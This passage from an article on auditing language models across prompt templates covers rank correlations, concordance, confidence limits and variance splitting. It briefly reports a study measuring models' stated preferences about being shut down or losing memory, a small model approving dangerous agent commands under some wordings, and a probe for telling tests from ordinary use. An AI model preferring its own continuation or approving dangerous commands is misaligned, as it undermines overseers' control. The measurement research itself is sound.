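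We can add this problem to the earlier model of a template's effect by dividing the model-specific shift into two parts. One part comes from the format and is the same for every template in that format. The other comes from the particular wording. Let T be the variance of the models' tendencies in log-odds, F the variance of the format part and W the variance of the wording part. If the three are independent and there is no sampling noise, the correlations between models' log-odds are:

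same format, different wording: (T + F)/(T + F + W)

different formats: T/(T + F + W)

Suppose the variance in models' scores is the sum of T (shared across formats), F (specific to a format) and W (specific to a wording). If T and F are both 1 and W is 0.1, two paraphrases in the same format correlate at 0.95, while two templates in different formats correlate at only 0.48. Averaging ten paraphrases in each format cuts W to 0.01, which raises the first correlation to almost 1 but the second to only 0.50. An auditor who adds paraphrases can therefore be surer of the ranking within one format, but still can't tell how much of that ranking is due to the format.

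Templates can also share an error in how researchers assembled the test. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions in two ways. Applications with White names scored higher on average than those with Black names under both rewordings, by 0.42 and 0.43 points, though the original instructions had shown no such gap. The gap came from the schedule that matched names to applications, which had given the Black names weaker applications in both versions, and not from a racial bias exposed by the rewording. When the researchers distributed the names evenly and ran the two rewordings again, the gap disappeared.

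A test-like appearance could have a similar effect. If an auditor reworded the instructions for dividing money among identical appeals, most models would probably still split it equally, so every version would show no bias and miss the gaps that appeared when the appeals told different stories. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* also warns that high reliability doesn't rule out a consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for longer answers.

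Agreement between formats can also be misleading, because capable models may do well on both. The ranking from one persuasion method, in which models argue for opinions on social issues, correlated more strongly with tests of general capability (ρ = 0.90) than with any other persuasion method. After the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicts, the mean correlation between methods fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

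### Can both results be right?

Two formats can rank models differently and both be accurate, because they may measure different behaviours. A low score on False Claim can mean that a model argues badly or that it declines to argue. Someone who wants to know what a released model will do when a user asks for misleading text should count the refusals. Someone who worries that an attacker will remove the model's safeguards needs to know how persuasive it is when it tries. The models rank differently on these two measures.

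The same reply applies to many changes of context. For example, a model writing a vlog script may choose the country it predicts a vlogger would choose. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate a change in the model's own preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants. The distinction may not matter to an auditor interested in what vlog scripts will contain.

It works less well for the aid study, because both prompts ask for "funding priority". A charity could use either format to decide whom to help first. The published averages suggest that Asian claimants would tend to come slightly ahead of White claimants with equally strong appeals if the charity had a model rate appeals one at a time and sorted them by score, but slightly behind if it asked the model for a ranking directly. Each result may correctly describe what the models do in that format, but neither supports a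 general claim that the models favour or penalize Asian claimants.

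## Which statistics and tests does each kind of claim need?

People usually use an audit to make a specific claim, such as that one model flatters more than another, that a model is the worst of those tested, or that a new version has improved. A high Spearman's ρ directly supports only the claim that rewording leaves the whole order roughly unchanged. The more specific claims need other tests, which the auditor should run under every template.

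| Claim | Does ρ bear on it? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A does it more than B | A little, because few pairs change order when ρ is high | Difference between A and B on the same items |
| C is the worst | Hardly, because first place can change when ρ is 0.98 | Difference between C and its closest rival |
| The rate is below 5% | No | Upper confidence limit |
| The rate fell since the last version | No | Difference between versions, with the same items, judge and cutoff |
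| A does it twice as often as B | No | Interval for the ratio |

### Claims about order

To show that model A flatters more than model B, the auditor calculates the difference between their rates under each template, with a confidence interval obtained by resampling the same items for both models. She must also decide which wordings the claim covers. Suppose A's log-odds of flattering are higher than B's by 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 under four templates, but lower by 0.1 under a fifth. The average difference is 0.5, and if the templates are a random sample of wordings, a t-test gives a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.97. This supports the claim that A flatters more on average across such wordings, but not that it flatters more under every one.

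A test that counts only which model scored higher on each template needs more templates, at least six, to meet the usual 5% standard. If a coin toss decided each result, five templates would all favour the same model one time in 16 (about 6%), while six would do so one time in 32 (about 3%).

Model C is the worst only if it scores worse than every other model, so the comparison with the runner-up matters most. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU under 100 templates and found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first under every template. But when they gave a judge 100 versions of its instructions for comparing four models of similar ability, the ranking of the four changed under 36% of the versions. An auditor who names a worst model should therefore report the gap between it and the runner-up, preferably measured on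 new responses, because the model may have ranked worst partly by luck.

### Claims about a rate

A claim that a model's rate is below 5% concerns one model, so its rank is irrelevant. To support the claim, the upper confidence limit must be below 5%, not just the measured rate. Six flattering responses in 200 give a rate of 3%, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits low rates) extends to 6.4%. Thirty in 1,000 give the same rate with an upper limit of 4.3%. These limits assume independent responses. If there are several responses per item, the auditor should instead compute the interval by resampling whole items.

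Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, applied a rule of this kind to every wording they tried. They tested whether seven small models could take over four routine jobs inside an AI agent, such as approving commands before the agent runs them. For each job, they set a pass mark in advance, based on how well simple programs without a language model perform, and required the confidence limit to clear it. They tested each model on each job with the original prompt and three paraphrases, giving 112 combinations of model, job and wording.

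None of the 112 passed. Three scores reached the pass mark, but their lower confidence limits fell below it. One belonged to Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 0.913 at choosing the right tool under one wording and 0.551 under another.

In the command-approval job, Qwen3-0.6B approved only 1.2% of dangerous commands under the original prompt but all of them under two of the paraphrases. It was no better at recognizing danger under the original prompt, because it also approved only 2.9% of the safe commands. An auditor who tested only dangerous commands with that prompt would have rated the model as very safe.

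An auditor needs to correct for multiple tests if a pass under any one wording is enough, but not if every wording must pass. Hu and Ramachandran point out that choosing the most favourable wording afterwards would measure the auditor's search for prompts rather than the model. Even a pass under every tested wording is weak evidence about untested wordings when the sample is small. If the true rate is below 5% under each of four randomly sampled wordings, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it exceeds 5% under fewer than 53% of the wordings they were drawn from. With ten wordings the figure is 26%, and getting it down to 5% takes 59.

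The microtask study also found a large change in a rate that barely affected a rank-based statistic. The researchers compressed Qwen3-4B by storing its weights less precisely. The share of dangerous commands that the model approved rose from about 41% to 89%, but the proportion of comparisons in which it gave a dangerous command a higher danger score than a safe one fell only from 0.895 to 0.830. The order of the scores had changed little, but the scores had shifted relative to the model's threshold for approving a command.

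To claim that a rate has fallen since the last version, the auditor has to run both versions under the same templates. A common shift then cancels out of the difference in log-odds, whereas under different templates it can look like progress. In the earlier five-model example, model 4 has a rate of 52.8% under template B and 20% under template A. An auditor who tested the old version with B and the new one with A would report a fall of 33 points even if the model hadn't changed. She can apply a new judge or cutoff to the old version's saved responses, but to try a new template she needs access to the old model.

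A ratio is even harder to establish. Model 4 flatters twice as often as model 3 under template A, 1.6 times as often under B and 1.07 times as often under C, although ρ is 1 between any two of these templates. Sampling noise also makes the ratio uncertain. With 200 independent responses from each model, measured rates of 20% and 10% give a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.2 to 3.3, which would justify "more often" but not "twice as often".

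### When the order is enough

If people use scores only to rank things, the level of the scores doesn't matter. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* takes this view of models that grade research articles from one to four stars. In its example, an expert grades four articles 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a model's average grades for them are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. Only the 3.0 matches the expert's grade, but anyone who used the model's averages to pick the best two articles would choose correctly. The study therefore treats rank correlations as "the only appropriate indicator of value or usefulness".

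An audit meets this condition when somebody will act only on the models' ranks. A company that has already decided to launch a chatbot may only need to know which of five models flatters least, and a laboratory with time to test three models by hand may only need to know which three look worst. The audit no longer meets the condition if the company could reject all five models, or wants to compare a model with a fixed limit, an earlier version or the cost of a safeguard.

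The article-scoring study mentions filtering out weak grant applications as one possible use. A funder who rejects the bottom fifth needs only ranks, while one who rejects everything below two stars needs accurate score levels. Gemma3, the study's main model, never gave an article less than two stars in over 1.6 million requests, so a funder using it with the two-star cutoff would reject nothing.

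The study's ρ also differs from the one an auditor usually reports. It measures accuracy by comparing the model's scores with an expert's, while the auditor's ρ measures only consistency between two templates.

Averaging over wordings helps even when only the order matters. In 15 of 16 sets of prompts, the correlation with the expert was 0.01 to 0.05 higher when the ten responses per article came from a mix of equivalent prompts than when they all came from a typical single prompt.

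### Measuring agreement between rates

An auditor who makes claims about levels needs a measure of how closely the rates agree. The simplest is the mean absolute difference, which is the size of the change in each model's rate between two templates, averaged over the models.

Bland–Altman limits also show the direction and spread of the changes. The auditor calculates each model's signed change, then sets the limits at the average change plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of models should fall between these limits.

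Lin's concordance coefficient combines correlation and level in one number. If x and y are the rates under the two templates, it is

2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

where s_xy is the covariance, s_x² and s_y² are the variances (all dividing by the number of models) and x̄ and ȳ are the mean rates. It equals 1 only if every model has the same rate under both templates. A common shift lowers it through the last term, and a change in the spread lowers it because the two variances no longer match.

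The five invented models show how far these measures can differ when the order is identical.

| Measure | Template A against B | Template A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Mean absolute difference | 22.3 points | 10.2 points |
| Average change | +22.3 points | −1.4 points |
| Bland–Altman limits | −1.5 to +46.1 points | −28.6 to +25.8 points |

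The Pearson correlation is almost as uninformative as ρ here, because it does not change when all the rates are multiplied by the same positive constant or have the same constant added to them. The average change between A and C is close to zero only because the rises and falls cancel out.

Concordance is lower for template C than for template B, even though the rates moved less than half as far under C, because all five models' rates under C fall within a range of 4 points. Like ρ, concordance also depends on which models the auditor includes, and a few models with extreme rates can raise it. Differences in percentage points are easier for most readers to use.

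The limits for A against B are also misleading, because the rise in percentage points is much larger for the highest model than for the lowest, so a single range describes neither well. On the log-odds scale, both limits are 1.5. An auditor should plot each model's change against its average rate before choosing a scale, and shouldn't rely heavily on limits from only five models.

*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026), a labour-economics study, reports several of these measures together. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku scored 3,666 work tasks from 0 to 100 for how much AI could help with them. Their scores had a ρ of 0.75 but differed by an average of 15.7 points per task, and Sonnet's scores were 8.6 points higher overall. The Bland–Altman limits for Sonnet's score minus Haiku's were roughly −26 and +44, which is too wide a range for anyone who needs the score of a particular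 task.

### Splitting the variance

With more than two templates, pairwise comparisons multiply quickly. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that psychologists developed for tests and ratings, instead estimates how much each part of the design contributes to the variation in results. If an auditor runs every model under every template more than once, she can split the variance in log-odds into four parts:

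- **Model:** differences between the models' averages over all templates.
- **Template:** the common shift.
- **Model-by-template:** the model-specific shifts.
- **Residual:** differences between repeated runs of the same model and template.

Without repeats, she can't separate the last two parts.

She can then calculate two coefficients, each between 0 and 1, for an audit that averages over t templates with r runs of each. V stands for variance.

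relative = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model-by-template)/t + V(residual)/(t × r)]

absolute = V(model) / [V(model) + V(template)/t + V(model-by-template)/t + V(residual)/(t × r)]

The relative and absolute coefficients differ only in the template term. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) states the general rule that absolute error also includes the effects that don't involve the thing being measured. An audit measures models, so a shift common to all models counts only towards absolute error. The relative coefficient suits claims about how models compare, and the absolute one suits claims about their rates.

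Templates A and B in the five-model example differ only by a common shift. If we treat the rates as exact, the variance in log-odds is 1.82 between models and 1.13 between templates, and the other two parts are zero. The relative coefficient is therefore 1, but the absolute coefficient for a single template is 1.82/(1.82 + 1.13) = 0.62. (Two templates are far too few to estimate a variance in a real audit.)

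The relative coefficient is also stricter than ρ because it reflects changes in the gaps between models as well as in their order. Between templates A and C, it is 0.19, although ρ is 1.

Once an auditor has estimated the four variances, she can predict how well a larger test would work. Suppose they are 1 for the model, 0.5 for the template and 0.25 for each of the other two parts.

| Design | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
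|---|---|---|
| One template, one run | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| One template, four runs | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Four templates, one run each | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Running four templates once each takes the same number of runs as running one template four times, but improves both coefficients much more. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, uses this kind of calculation to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

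An absolute coefficient of 0.80 is not enough to support a claim about a rate, because the coefficient depends on how widely the models differ. In the last row of the table, the error in one model's average has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. Around a measured rate of 5%, that gives a 95% range from about 2% to 12%. A claim about a 5% limit would therefore need the error rather than the coefficient.

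### Variance splits in practice

Few researchers have applied this method to models' behaviour under different prompts, and those who have mostly report low coefficients. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five prompt formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Three models gave too many unusable answers and were left out of the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. Even averaged over all five formats, a model's ranking of the outcomes had a relative coefficient of only 0.348, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The formats range from a forced choice to a direct request for an exchange rate, so paraphrases of one question would probably agree much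 better.

Adding items helps little when the disagreement comes from the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a score for how well a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The score is calculated by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't, and Noël tried 36 pairs of wordings on four sizes of the same model. For one pair of wordings, the relative coefficient was 0.018 and the absolute coefficient was 0.014. An unlimited number of items would raise the relative coefficient only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541. The score is not a behaviour rate, so the coefficients in an audit may be much higher, but an auditor could use the same calculation to decide whether to write more items or more templates.

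Coefficients calculated from only a few models are very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured the safety of five models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and manages its work). The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the comparison could be anywhere from nearly useless to good.

A coefficient can also be high because the auditor held something fixed, such as the prompt template. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that two raters' marks usually correlate well partly because both mark answers to the same essay question. Some of the correlation therefore reflects students' luck with that question rather than their ability. Similarly, two judges who score responses to one template may rank the models alike partly because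 both rankings include the template's effect on each model.

### A claim of consistent rankings

Espinal Maya also tested four versions of the question about AI and work, using 329 tasks. Tasks account for 14% of the variance, prompts for 22% and residual noise for 64%. Espinal Maya concludes from these figures and the rank correlations that the prompts change the scale but the rankings are robust. Version D is about how resistant a task is to AI, so its correlations appear here with the sign reversed.

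| Version | B: productivity gain | C: change in value | D: resistance, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: original question | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| B: productivity gain | – | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| C: change in value | – | – | 0.33 |

Espinal Maya calls these rankings "highly consistent", which is hard to accept for version C. If the scores are roughly normal, a ρ of 0.45 means that two versions rank about 35% of task pairs in opposite orders, and a ρ of 0.33 means about 39%, compared with 50% by chance. The conclusion that the ranking of occupations is robust goes even further beyond the evidence, because these correlations compare tasks. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the question differs across the four versions.

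The variance split doesn't support the claim either. Tasks account for 14% of the variance and prompts for 22%, yet the study's summary says that variance between tasks "dominates" variance between prompts. The remaining 64%, which the study calls noise, must include any tendency of particular tasks to score higher under particular prompts, and this tendency would reorder the tasks. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) is more careful and includes the prompt's interactions when it argues that its choice of prompts matters little.

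The variance split doesn't fit well with the correlations in any case. If the percentages are variance components, the relative coefficient for one prompt is 14/(14 + 64) = 0.18, but it should be close to the average correlation between two prompts, which is 0.61. A likely explanation is that version D wasn't reversed before the variance calculation, though the study doesn't report whether it was. A task that AI can help with would then score high on three versions and low on the fourth, which would shrink the differences between tasks' averages. Until this is settled, the 14% is poor evidence for or against stable rankings.

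### Reporting results over many templates

When an auditor has tried many templates, a single average per model hides the templates on which the model scores poorly. Maia Polo and colleagues propose reporting the whole distribution of scores, including the median and the extremes. Running every item under 100 templates would take a lot of compute, so their method, PromptEval, runs a small, balanced sample of item-template combinations and predicts the scores for the rest.

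In its simplest version, PromptEval gives each template a number for how much it helps the model and each item a number for its difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are the template's number minus the item's. The method fits these numbers and uses them to estimate the model's score under every template. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates from as many responses as it takes to run two templates in full. About 200 responses, or roughly 1% of all combinations, were usually enough to estimate the median, but the extremes needed more.

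An audit would count flattering responses instead of correct ones, and the 95th percentile would show how high the rate of flattery goes under unfavourable wordings. Rare behaviours would need many more responses, however. If a model flatters in 2% of its responses, 200 responses contain about four cases, too few to show which templates provoke flattery.

*Prompt Stability Matters* (2025) criticises PromptEval for not measuring how results vary across repeated runs of the same prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) points out that template averages can also hide changes in a model's answers to individual items, as happened with Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge.

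CreditAudit reduces each model's results to a mean and a standard deviation, σ, across system prompts. Song and colleagues tested 13 models on three benchmarks and found that σ ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points of accuracy. They recommend prioritising stability over a high score when a product will use many different prompts.

Averaging over benchmarks can make a model look steadier than it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest overall σ, 2.63, but on one of the three benchmarks its σ was 11.07.

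CreditAudit also grades models from AAA to BBB according to their σ quartile among the models tested, so about a quarter of them get the lowest grade even if all are stable. Llama-3.3-70B got an A with a σ of 2.04, and Llama-3-8B got a BBB with a σ of 2.09.

An auditor who used σ for behaviour rates would have to account for shifts common to all models. Song and colleagues checked that their system prompts barely changed the average score across models, so they could treat σ as a sign of each model's own sensitivity. In the five-model example, σ across templates A and B would be 4.5 points for the lowest model and 24.7 for the highest, although both moved by the same amount in log-odds. Subtracting each template's average log-odds across models before calculating σ would fix this. EMERGE's coefficient of variation has the opposite weakness, since it exaggerates trivial changes when a rate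 is near zero.

### What to report

- The exact claim, and whether it covers only the tested wordings or others like them.
- The full text of the templates, the judge's prompt and the cutoff, with a note of what the auditor fixed before seeing results.
- Every model's rate under every template, with its interval and the number of items and responses.
- The common shift of each template and the largest model-specific shifts.
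- The mean and lowest ρ or τ between templates, next to the repeat reliability, the number of models and the number of ties.
- For a claim about order, the difference between the models concerned under each template.
- For a claim about a rate, the highest upper limit under any template, or the change or ratio under each.
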